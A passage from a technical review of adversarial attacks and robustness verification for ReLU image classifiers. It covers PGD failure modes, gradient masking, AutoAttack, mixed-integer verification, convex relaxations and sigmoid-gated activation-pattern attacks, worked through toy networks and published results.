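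The multi-layer theorem applies only to networks far larger than any practical one. Its proof requires every layer to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. The theorem explains how a network can stay nearly linear despite many kinks, but it gives no success rate for attacks on networks of ordinary size.

### Why robust networks can escape these theorems

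With the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, 1,000 steps of PGD failed on 62% of test images for one of the adversarially trained networks that Doldo and colleagues attacked. That budget would be more than enough if trained networks behaved like random ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so ‖x‖/√d is at most 1, while changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.7.

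Such a network violates the theorems' main assumption, that the weights are independent of the input. Adversarial training adjusts the weights on perturbed images until the margin is large compared with the change an attacker can cause. Bubeck and colleagues note that training against one-step attacks makes a network somewhat robust to them, though multi-step attacks still break it. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones.

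### What agreement between restarts can show

Mądry and colleagues looked for missed adversarial examples by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, although the end points were far apart. They concluded that gradient methods were unlikely to find a much higher loss, but said that isolated points with a higher loss could still exist.

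A larger version of the one-input network shows how both can be true. Take 20 inputs and the margin

F(x) = f(x₁) + … + f(x₂₀) + 1.9,

where f is the margin of the one-input network and every xᵢ lies in [−1, 1]. PGD's sign step moves each coordinate exactly as it did before. From a random start, a coordinate reaches −1 with probability 30%, where f = −0.1, and otherwise gets stuck near 0.5, where f is about 0.2. If k coordinates get stuck, F ends at about −0.1 + 0.3k, so the attack succeeds only when none does. This has probability 0.3²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

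Running 100,000 restarts on this network would give final margins with an average of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the lowest would most likely be 1.1 or 1.4. These results would look as consistent as those of Mądry and colleagues, yet the point (−1, …, −1) is adversarial. In general, after 100,000 failures we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 100,000 random starts would succeed, but we learn little about whether an adversarial example exists.

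### Kinks, saturated losses and gradient masking

Gradient attacks also fail for reasons other than kinks. One is a saturated loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is J = log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and its gradient is

∇J = −∇f / (1 + eᶠ).

When the margin f is large, the denominator makes this gradient tiny. A sign step uses only the gradient's sign, so the attack still works until rounding turns the gradient into exact zeros. For example, multiplying the final layer's weights and bias by 1,000 doesn't change the one-input network's decisions, but it raises the margin at the starting point from 0.3 to 300. In 32-bit arithmetic the factor 1/(1 + e³⁰⁰) is zero, so PGD on the cross-entropy loss never moves. The gradient of the margin doesn't contain this factor, so the rounding doesn't affect it.

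Gradient attacks can also fail because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients are uninformative although adversarial examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of it. Some of these defences processed the image with steps that have no useful derivative, and others added randomness or made gradients vanish or explode. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

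They also listed warning signs of masking, such as random sampling finding adversarial examples where a gradient attack fails, or an attack with an unlimited budget falling short of 100% success. Kinks can produce both of these signs without any masking defence. In the one-input network, 6% of random points in the allowed interval are adversarial, while PGD from x = 0 with a step of 0.2 stays trapped at any budget.

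Three measurements at the points the attack visits separate the causes better. The first compares the gradient of the loss with the gradient of the margin. The second checks whether a tiny step against the margin's gradient lowers the margin by the predicted amount. The third repeats this check with the attack's real step size and records which neurons switch on or off.

| Cause | Gradient of the loss | Tiny step against the margin's gradient | Full step | Remedy to try first |
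|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinks | Not zero | Margin falls as predicted | Prediction fails and neurons switch | Other starting points or a search over activation patterns |
| Saturated loss | Zero, or lost in rounding | Margin falls as predicted | May work well on the margin | Attack the margin instead |
| Masking by non-differentiable or random steps | Zero, wrong or noisy | Prediction fails | Prediction fails | Substitute a usable gradient, average over the randomness, or use no gradients |

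At x = 0.48 in the one-input network, a step of 0.01 lowers the margin by 0.002, as the slope predicts. A step of 0.03 should lower it by 0.006 but leaves it unchanged. This mismatch reveals a kink, where neuron b switches on and changes the slope.

The categories can overlap. A deterministic ReLU network has an exact gradient almost everywhere, but if that gradient changes very quickly, it may be as little use to an attacker as a masked one. The test also cannot show whether an adversarial example exists.

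### Stronger searches over the input

Random restarts help when a reasonable share of starting points leads to an adversarial example. But uniform pixel noise can leave the class scores almost unchanged, so the restarts may differ little from one another. In *Diversity can be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) choose starting points with more varied class scores. Their method draws a random weight for each class, takes a few gradient steps to increase the weighted sum of the scores, and runs PGD from the resulting point. These output-diversified starts still depend on gradients, so they can miss linear regions that the gradient steps don't reach.

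*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adapts the step size. APGD begins with steps of twice the budget and adds momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. If progress has been poor at a set checkpoint, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. The large early steps can jump over ridges, and the small later ones reduce zigzagging but cannot leave a trap.

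An attack can avoid saturation by changing its objective. It can minimize the margin directly, or use Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not change this ratio.

The choice of rival class also affects whether an attack succeeds. The untargeted margin is the smallest of the K − 1 margins against individual rivals, and taking this minimum adds concave kinks wherever the closest rival changes. Descent tends to move towards whichever rival was closest at the start, even if another class is easier to reach further away from there. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) therefore runs a separate attack against each rival. This multi-targeted attack removes the kinks caused by changes of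 rival, but not those inside the network, and it takes K − 1 times as much computation.

AutoAttack combines several of these ideas in a standard sequence. It runs APGD on the cross-entropy loss, then a targeted APGD on the difference-of-logits ratio, then FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a decision boundary. Its last component, Square Attack, changes random square patches and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Much of the apparent robustness had come from weak attacks. Yu and Gao's MNIST experiments have the same problem, because their PGD baseline is weak. Zhang and colleagues' branch-and-bound attack still breaks some inputs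 that AutoAttack misses.

### Detecting when PGD repeats itself

In plain PGD with a fixed step, the next point depends only on the current one, so if the attack returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same moves forever. In the one-input network with a step of 0.2, the sequence 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 proves that the attack has failed from this starting point. Doldo and colleagues store a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation and stop at the first repeat. This check does not change the measured robust accuracy.

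They tested this on 12 adversarially robust models with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Cycle detection removed about 90% of the steps on four of the five ImageNet models and 42% on the fifth. It removed less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 models, because PGD rarely repeated a point within the limit, and over 95% on the other two. When PGD found an adversarial example, it took a median of two or three steps on every model.

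All the observed cycles lay on the surface of the allowed ball, unlike the cycle in the one-input network. In one example on a CIFAR-10 model, PGD alternated between two points, and the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7. For sign vectors without zeros, this means that the sign flipped for 15% of the pixels at each step and stayed the same for the other 85%. In a ReLU network, such flips can come from a kink or from a change in how strongly the cross-entropy loss weights each rival class. Several of the tested models are transformers with smooth activations, so cycling alone is not evidence of ReLU kinks.

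The saved steps can be used for new random starts. With a total limit of 500 steps on the seven CIFAR models, restarting after each cycle lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points compared with a single run. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' finding that restarts end at similar losses.

Doldo and colleagues also claim that plain PGD is often a stronger attack than APGD. In their comparison, PGD with cycle detection left fewer images unbroken than APGD on five of the seven models. The difference was between 7 and 12 percentage points on four of these (for example, 59.05% unbroken against 70.09%) and 0.22 points on the fifth. APGD was stronger on the other two models, by 0.5 and 1.2 points.

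The count overstates the evidence against APGD. The paper reports APGD results only with the cross-entropy loss, using 500 steps per image spread over five starts, and reports that switching to the difference-of-logits ratio changed little. The large gaps are also hard to explain, since both attacks use the same gradients and APGD begins with several random starts. An unnoticed difference in how the two programs handled some of the models could have produced them, but the paper does not identify the cause. Its results do support running PGD first, because it is fast, and using slower attacks only on the images where it fails.

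### Changing only the backward pass

Some attacks compute the network's output normally but replace the derivative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use this against gradient masking. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, so their attack keeps the rounding in the forward pass but treats it as the identity when calculating the gradient.

Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, apply a similar change to the ReLUs. Their method, linear backpropagation, treats the derivative of every ReLU from a chosen layer onwards as 1, even if the neuron is off. In the gradient formula, this replaces diag(z⁽ˡ⁾) with the identity matrix for those layers. The forward pass still uses the real ReLUs, so the attack still uses the true scores to evaluate its results.

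In the one-input network, counting all three neurons as on gives a slope of −0.2 + 0.6 + 1 = 1.4 at every point, so the attack always steps left and reaches the adversarial input at −1. This success is fragile because linear backpropagation counts neurons that are off, no matter how far the input is from switching them on. Suppose a fourth neuron contributed −10 ReLU(x − 5) to the margin. It would be off for every allowed input and change no score, but the surrogate slope would become −8.6. The attack would then always step right and fail, even from starting points where the ordinary gradient succeeds.

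Guo and colleagues designed the method for transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on others. They computed examples on a VGG-19 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, then measured how often these fooled different architectures. Better transfer means the surrogate gradient depends less on details of the source network. Better transfer does not show that the method finds adversarial examples on the source network that PGD misses, which is what matters for hard instances.

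### Gradient coherence during an attack

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, tracked the gradient along the path of an attack to compare supervised image classifiers with ones trained by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the network picks a class, half the time by sampling from its own probabilities and half the time uniformly at random, and training makes that class more likely only if it is correct. They attacked a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 250 PGD steps of length 0.3 and an ℓ2 budget of 7.

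For the supervised network, the cosine similarity between successive gradients was about 0.8, and PGD reduced accuracy to 5%. For the network trained by reinforcement learning, the similarity was about −0.2, and accuracy under PGD was 56%. A negative similarity means that each step partly undoes the previous one, as when an input zigzags across a kink.

The distance that PGD travels depends on how well its steps agree. If the steps are s₁, …, s_T, then

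‖s₁ + … + s_T‖² = Σ ‖sₜ‖² + 2 Σ sᵢ·sⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs i < j. Ignoring the edge of the budget, 250 unrelated steps of length 0.3 would carry the input about 4.7 from its start. With a similarity of −0.2 between neighbouring steps and none between the others, the distance would be about 3.7. A perfectly coherent attack would reach the limit of 7 after 24 steps.

Zou and colleagues also blame the smaller gradients of the network trained by reinforcement learning. These gradients had a length of about 0.1 instead of 0.6. But their ℓ2 attack divides each gradient by its length, so a small gradient does not shorten the step. Their theoretical bound on how fast the loss can grow assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every kink. The formula for the distance travelled does not rely on this assumption.

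Their own data show that PGD missed most of the adversarial examples. In another test, PGD with sign steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 reduced the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning to 4.18%. Changing each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 16/255 gives a perturbation with Euclidean length at most 3.48, so every image from that attack is also within an ℓ2 budget of 3.5. PGD with ℓ2 steps at that budget left the network's accuracy at 65.52%. At least 61% of the test images therefore had an adversarial example that the ℓ2 attack missed. The same comparison for the supervised network gives 14%.

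Transfer attacks confirm this, because adversarial examples made on the supervised network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%. Under AutoAttack's first component, accuracy was 16.71% for the reinforcement-learning network and 15.42% for the supervised one, so the large difference under ℓ2 PGD almost disappeared. The supervised network had 5% accuracy under PGD, and a nominally stronger attack should not leave it with more, so the AutoAttack figures may use a different norm or budget.

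By this report's definition, the network trained by reinforcement learning masks its gradients, and a different kind of step on the same input was enough to reveal the masking. Zou and colleagues did not record which neurons switched between steps, so we cannot tell from their measurements how much of the low coherence came from kinks.

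## Exact search with on/off variables and its linear relaxation

A gradient attack searches only over the input, which determines the activation pattern. An exact attack treats both the input and the pattern as variables of a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden neuron gets a variable z, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Fixing every z makes the network affine and leaves an ordinary linear program. Given enough time, a MIP solver either returns an adversarial example or proves that none exists within the allowed perturbation.

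### Four inequalities per neuron

Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation g lies between l and u for every allowed input, with l < 0 < u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, tie the neuron's output h to g with four inequalities:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ g,  h ≤ uz,  h ≤ g − l(1 − z),  where z is 0 or 1.

The inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ g hold for any ReLU, whose output is never negative and never below its pre-activation. The other two depend on whether the neuron is off (z = 0) or on (z = 1). When z = 0, h ≤ uz becomes h ≤ 0, so the output must be zero, and h ≤ g − l(1 − z) becomes h ≤ g − l, which holds anyway because g is never below l. When z = 1, the first becomes h ≤ u, which holds anyway, and the second becomes h ≤ g, which together with h ≥ g gives h = g.

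The solver can't assign a neuron the wrong state, because no output would satisfy the constraints. If z = 0 while g is positive, the output would have to be at least g and at most zero. If z = 1 while g is negative, the output would have to equal g without being negative. Both states are possible only when g = 0, and both then give an output of zero.

In the rest of the program, each layer's weights and biases give linear equations, an ℓ∞ budget gives two inequalities per pixel, and the solver minimises the margin. To find the closest adversarial example instead, the solver minimises the distance from x₀ under the constraint that a wrong class scores at least as high as the true one. The program stays linear for the ℓ∞ norm, but the ℓ2 norm needs a solver that handles a quadratic objective.

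### Neurons of fixed sign

A neuron needs a variable z only if it can switch within the budget. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and h = g. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and h = 0. In the one-input network with a budget of 1, the pre-activation of neuron a lies between 0 and 2, so only b and c need variables.

Because of this, the solving time depends much more on how many neurons can switch than on how many there are. One of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 48,064 ReLUs, but with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 they could fix the sign of all but 312 on average, and the solver took 46 seconds per image. Another network had just 500 ReLUs, but they could not fix the sign of 298 of them, and the solver took 312 seconds.

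The quickest way to find l and u is interval arithmetic, which takes the worst case of each of the neuron's inputs separately and adds them up. Solving a linear program for each bound is slower, but it takes the earlier layers into account and gives a narrower interval. Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first and solve the linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still unknown.

Loose bounds still give the correct answer, but they can make the search far slower. On a network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues solved the main program in 0.08 seconds per image. This rose to 56 seconds when they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of the allowed neighbourhood, and to 133 seconds when they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|. In the last case, computing the bounds took over an hour.

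### The triangle around the ReLU

Tight bounds matter because the solver uses branch and bound instead of trying every activation pattern. It first solves a linear program in which every z can take any value from 0 to 1, then fixes the variables one at a time. An attacker can also use the first step, called a relaxation, on its own.

With z free to vary, h ≤ uz requires z ≥ h/u, and the last inequality requires z ≤ (g − l − h)/(−l). A suitable z exists exactly when

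h ≤ u(g − l)/(u − l).

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ g, this defines a triangle in the plane of g and h, with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU follows the two lower edges, while the relaxation allows every point of the triangle. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Ehlers (2017) built a verifier around this linear approximation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*.

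For a network with one hidden layer, the sign of the downstream slope determines which edge the solver uses. If the slope is positive, a higher output raises the margin, so the solver takes the lowest output allowed, which is the real ReLU. If it is negative, the solver takes the upper edge. The relaxation therefore keeps convex kinks and removes concave ones. Every local minimum of a linear program is also global, so the solver can't get stuck in a worse one. Yu and Gao's sigmoid relaxation lacks this guarantee because it is not convex.

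In the one-input network, neuron b has a positive downstream slope and keeps its real output, max(0, x − 0.5). Neuron c has a negative one, and its pre-activation lies between −1.4 and 0.6, so its relaxed output is 0.6(−x − 0.4 + 1.4)/2 = 0.3(1 − x). The relaxed margin is

0.5 − 0.2(x + 1) + 0.6 max(0, x − 0.5) − 0.3(1 − x) = 0.1x + 0.6 max(0, x − 0.5).

This function increases over the whole interval, so its minimum is −0.1, at x = −1. The real margin there is also −0.1, so the relaxation has found an adversarial example that PGD from x = 0 missed. The relaxation removes the ridge at x = −0.4, so the slope at x = 0 is 0.1 instead of −0.2.

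The relaxation can also prove that no adversarial example exists. With a budget of 0.8, the relaxed margin is 0.1 + 0.05x + 0.6 max(0, x − 0.5), and its minimum is 0.06. This is positive, so there is none within this budget. Bounding each neuron separately could not prove this, because it gave a lower bound of −0.26.

Loose pre-activation bounds would prevent such a proof. If the program used −10 and 10 for neuron c with a budget of 1, the relaxed minimum would fall from −0.1 to −4.8. With the larger triangle, the relaxed output of c would be 5.3 at x = −1, where its real output is 0.6.

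### Relaxed solutions that are not adversarial

A relaxed solution may use outputs that the real network never produces. Take the margin

f(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

on [−1, 1], which equals 0.5 − |x|. Both pre-activations lie between −1 and 1, and both neurons have negative downstream slopes, so their relaxed outputs are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1 at every x, and the relaxed margin is −0.5 everywhere. A solver may therefore return x = 0, where the real margin is 0.5, the highest value on the interval. The relaxation treats both neurons as half on, with an output of 0.5 each, although their real outputs are zero.

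The lower bound of −0.5 is tight here, since f(−1) = f(1) = −0.5, but the attacker can't tell from it where to search. No other convex relaxation would help, because the highest convex function that never exceeds 0.5 − |x| on this interval is the constant −0.5.

The bound can also be lower than the real minimum. If we add 2 ReLU(x − 0.4) + 2 ReLU(−x − 0.4) to the margin, its real minimum becomes 0.1, at x = −0.4 and x = 0.4, so no adversarial example exists. The new neurons have positive downstream slopes, so the relaxation keeps their real outputs. These are zero between −0.4 and 0.4, so the relaxed minimum is still −0.5.

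An attacker must run every relaxed solution through the real network. If the real margin is negative, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the solution can serve as a starting point for PGD, though not always a good one. In the first example, software treats both neurons as off at x = 0 and returns a gradient of zero, so PGD does not move. If PGD starts from x = 0.01 instead, it reaches the adversarial input at x = 1.

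Another repair rounds each z to 0 or 1 and solves the linear program for that activation pattern. At x = 0 both variables are 0.5. Rounding one up and the other down selects one half of the interval, and the linear program finds the adversarial input at the end of that half. Rounding both up requires x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, which leaves only x = 0. In larger networks, rounding may give a pattern that no input produces.

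### What exact solvers showed about PGD

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers used exact solvers to measure directly, for the first time, what gradient attacks miss. On every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network they tested, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image on which PGD had succeeded and for some on which it had failed. Four of the MNIST networks had the same architecture, with two convolutional layers and 4,804 ReLUs. Each was trained with a linear-programming bound to resist perturbations within a different ℓ∞ budget. For every test image on all four networks, the solver either found an adversarial example or proved that none existed within the budget, so the error rates in the fourth column are exact.

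| Budget ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error under the best attack | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column, which we calculated from the others, counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. PGD failed even when there were few kinks. With the largest budget, only about 173 of the 4,804 neurons could switch, and PGD still missed 43% of the vulnerable images.

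PGD rarely failed when the distance to the closest adversarial example was well below the budget ε, but it failed far more often when that distance approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues expected this, since fewer random starting points probably lead to a distant adversarial region. The one-input network behaves the same way, because its closest adversarial input uses 87.5% of the budget. PGD had only one random start per image in this comparison, so restarts would presumably have found some of the examples it missed.

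In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much further from the original image a gradient attack ends up than the closest adversarial example. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the distance plus a penalty for not yet reaching the target class. They found the closest example's distance to within 0.001 by binary search, using Katz and colleagues' exact solver, Reluplex. They tested 90 cases, with ten images each attacked towards the nine wrong classes, on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons.

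Reluplex finished 38 of these cases for the ordinary network in the ℓ∞ norm. The attack's average distance was 0.042, and the optimal average was 0.038. For an adversarially trained version, Reluplex finished 81 cases, with an average of 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the optimum. The mean gap was 11.6% for both networks, but in many cases the closest example was 30% or 40% nearer than the one the attack found.

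Carlini and colleagues attribute these large gaps to local minima. Gradient descent often started by moving away from the closest adversarial example. When they first took a small step towards that example, descent converged to it, while random steps did not help much. An attacker doesn't know the right direction in advance, so this test is not a usable attack, but it shows that the failure came from how descent started rather than from its later steps.

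In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average exact distance to the closest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165. The training had therefore done more than hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks. Carlini and colleagues also counted how many neurons switched on or off between each image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the two networks.

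*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) found smaller gaps in a larger comparison. It ran seven simple attacks on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, kept the closest adversarial example found for each image, and compared its distance with the exact minimum from Tjeng and colleagues' solver. The networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. Together, the attacks overestimated the minimum distance by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. A faster version of the attacks, which took about eight hours on a desktop computer, did almost as well.

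These averages leave out the images for which the solver did not find the exact distance in time, 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. The attacks may have done worse on these. The small gaps are compatible with the many misses in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, because robust training can push many closest examples to just inside the budget. An attack that overestimates the distance by 4% fails only if the budget lies between the true distance and the overestimate. PGD with one start is also weaker than the seven attacks together.

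Exact solvers are little use as attacks when they run out of time. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave Tjeng and colleagues' solver up to an hour per problem on an ordinarily trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With a budget of 0.05, PGD and the solver both gave an error rate of 53.37%. The solver proved only 6% of the images safe and found no adversarial examples among the roughly 41% left undecided.

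### Relaxations that guide gradient steps

An attack can use a relaxation to choose its direction without solving a MIP. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, do this by computing linear bounds on the network's output over a small box around the current input. For a neuron that can switch inside the box, the bounds are two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). One is the upper edge of the triangle, and the other passes through the origin.

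The slope of the resulting bounds on the output is the interval gradient. It follows the ordinary gradient formula, except that each neuron that can switch within the box gets weight u/(u − l) instead of 0 or 1. A neuron that stays off throughout the box still gets weight 0, unlike in linear backpropagation.

At each step, the attack starts with a small box and enlarges it until the bounds no longer prove the box safe, or until its radius reaches about half the budget. It then moves along the interval gradient. After a set number of steps, it runs ordinary PGD from the resulting point, because the bounds are too loose to locate an adversarial example precisely.

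The size of the box can change the direction of the attack. In the one-input network, a box that covers the whole interval gives neurons a, b and c weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.3. The interval gradient is −0.2 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.25, so the attack moves left, towards the adversarial inputs. A box of radius 0.5 around x = 0 contains no input that switches b on, and c gets a weight of only 0.1. The interval gradient is then −0.1, so the attack moves right, as PGD does. A larger box includes more distant regions, but in a deep network it also makes the bounds looser, and their slope may then send the attack in the wrong direction.

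Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 1,024 MNIST images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, using three adversarially trained networks. On a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, it succeeded on 56.2% of images, compared with 39.2% for PGD. With five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, the rates were 44.4% and 34.4%. On a public convolutional network trained by Mądry and colleagues, they were 11.6% and 7.2%. Wang and colleagues report an average relative improvement over PGD of 47%, but they appear to have used the weaker Carlini–Wagner result as the baseline for the five-layer network. Using PGD as the baseline for all three networks gives about 45%.

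PGD had the same running time as the interval attack on the two fully connected networks, which allowed about 7,200 and 42,000 PGD steps, compared with 20 interval steps. Restarts would have been a better use of the time than more steps. Wang and colleagues did try 100,000 random starts for two images. PGD failed from all of them, with final losses in a narrow range, while the interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000. They had chosen these images because PGD failed on them and the interval attack did not, so the counts do not show how common such images are. Still, the results show that Mądry and colleagues' restart test can miss adversarial examples on trained networks too.

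### How tight neuron-by-neuron relaxations can be

Salman and colleagues prove that no method relaxing each ReLU separately, using only the bounds on its pre-activation, can give a better bound than the triangle. Solving the dual problem, a common way to compute such bounds, does not give a better one either. To measure this limit, they solved the triangle relaxation exactly, including a linear program for every neuron's bounds. This took more than 22 years of processor time over all their experiments.

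The relaxation remained loose on networks that had not been trained for it. For an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a budget of 0.1, it proved 38% of the images safe, while the exact solver proved 66% safe. So at least 27% of the images had no adversarial example, but their relaxed minimum was not positive. Any relaxed solution with a negative margin for these images was spurious. On networks trained with a linear-programming bound, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

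*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) gets past this limit while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle relaxation uses only the neuron's pre-activation, whereas the paper's relaxation uses each input to the neuron. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ), where n is even and every input lies between −1 and 1. If half the inputs are 1 and the other half are −1, the true output is 0. The pre-activation bounds are l = −n and u = n, so the triangle allows any output from 0 to n/2. The paper's relaxation allows only 0, because it is exact at every corner of the input box.

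This relaxation may need exponentially many inequalities, but a fast procedure finds one that the current solution violates, so the solver can add them as needed. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report that even their faster method, which does not solve a linear program, verified more inputs than the full triangle relaxation.

The new relaxation doesn't help with the four-neuron example, because each neuron there has a single input, and for one input it is the same as the triangle relaxation. The problem is that it allows ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) to be high at the same time. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) describes relaxations that account for the dependence between neurons by treating groups of them jointly. The smallest convex set that contains all the joint outputs of the four neurons would give the correct minimum of 0.1.

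Changing the network's weights can't always make up for a weak relaxation. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that the triangle relaxation cannot analyse max(x, y) exactly, whichever finite ReLU network computes it, even though the function can be written with a single ReLU as y + ReLU(x − y). Joint relaxations avoid some of these errors, but they take more computation as the groups of ReLUs grow, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier to compute than the original problem.

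## Relaxing the activation pattern with sigmoids

Yu and Gao keep the on/off variables of the mixed-integer program but replace the solver with gradient steps. Their method, Activation-Descent Regularization (ADR-GD), gives every hidden neuron a gate, a separate variable that sets whether the neuron counts as on. It updates the gates together with the input. A penalty discourages mismatches between the gates and the real activation pattern but doesn't forbid them, so the attack can target a pattern before the input reaches the region where that pattern holds.

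### Gates that do not depend on the input

In the basic version, each gate νⱼ is either 0 or 1. The gated network multiplies each pre-activation by its gate instead of applying the ReLU:

g⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ diag(ν⁽ˡ⁾) g⁽ˡ⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾.

If the gates match the real activation pattern, the gated network gives the same output as the real one. Otherwise, it computes the affine function for the pattern ν, even though the input lies outside that pattern's region.

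ADR-GD maximises an objective J. For an untargeted attack this is the cross-entropy loss on the true class, and for a targeted attack it is minus the cross-entropy loss on the target class. In the one-input network we can simply take J = −f, which gives neurons a, b and c downstream slopes of 0.2, −0.6 and 1. The gated objective is then

J(x, ν) = −0.5 + 0.2 ν_a (x + 1) − 0.6 ν_b (x − 0.5) + ν_c (−x − 0.4).

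At x = 0 the real pattern is (1, 0, 0) and J has slope 0.2, so a gradient step goes right, towards the trap. Opening the gate of c changes the objective to −0.7 − 0.8x, the affine function of the leftmost region. The input is still in the middle region, but the slope is now negative, so a step goes left, towards the adversarial inputs. Whether the search succeeds therefore depends on which gates it opens.

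### Which gates to flip

Yu and Gao's rule for flipping a gate starts from the derivative of the output with respect to that gate, which is the neuron's downstream slope times its pre-activation. They divide by the pre-activation and use only the sign of the remaining downstream slope. The gate should be open if the sign is positive and closed if it is negative. Gates that are already in the right state don't change, nor do gates of neurons whose pre-activation is exactly zero.

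The rule relies on the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. If a neuron's downstream slope is positive, turning it on can only raise the objective, and if the slope is negative, turning it on can only lower it. In the one-input network at x = 0, the rule keeps a on and b off and switches c on, which gives (1, 0, 1), the pattern of the region that contains all the adversarial inputs.

However, the rule does not account for how far the input would have to move. Suppose the margin again contained the extra term −10 ReLU(x − 5), which is zero for every allowed input. The new neuron has a downstream slope of 10 for J, so the rule opens its gate. The slope of the gated objective becomes 0.2 − 1 + 10 = 9.2, and the input moves right. Yu and Gao acknowledge that some patterns require large changes in the input, so they add a penalty and make the gates continuous.

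### Sigmoid gates

The continuous version replaces νⱼ with a variable ηⱼ between 0 and 1 and passes it through a sigmoid centred at 1/2:

sig(η) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(η − 1/2))).

The gated network multiplies each pre-activation by sig(ηⱼ). The main experiments set the steepness α to 2000, which makes the sigmoid almost a step function. It rises from 0.00005 at η = 0.495 to 0.99995 at η = 0.505.

This differs from smoothing the ReLU. A smoothed ReLU computes its gate from the pre-activation, so the input still determines the pattern. In ADR-GD, a gate can be open while the neuron's pre-activation is negative. The neuron then passes a negative number to the next layer, which a real ReLU never does.

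A low steepness makes the gated network inaccurate. With α = 20, a gate at η = 0.55 lets through only 73% of the pre-activation, and such errors multiply from layer to layer. The resulting function doesn't correspond to any activation pattern. Yu and Gao found that α = 20 gave worse results than ordinary gradient ascent.

A high steepness α makes the gates hard to move, because the derivative of the sigmoid, α sig(η)(1 − sig(η)), is close to zero unless η is close to 1/2. With α = 2000, the derivative is 500 at η = 1/2, 0.09 at η = 0.505 and 0.000004 at η = 0.51. At η = 0 or η = 1 it is around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The starting values of the gates therefore matter, but Yu and Gao specify only that the gates initially match the pattern of the starting input. Gates at 0.499 and 0.501 would satisfy this and respond to the objective at once, but so would gates at 0 and 1, which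 would not respond at all. Yu and Gao also normalise the gradients in their implementation, which can enlarge a tiny gradient but not one that is exactly zero.

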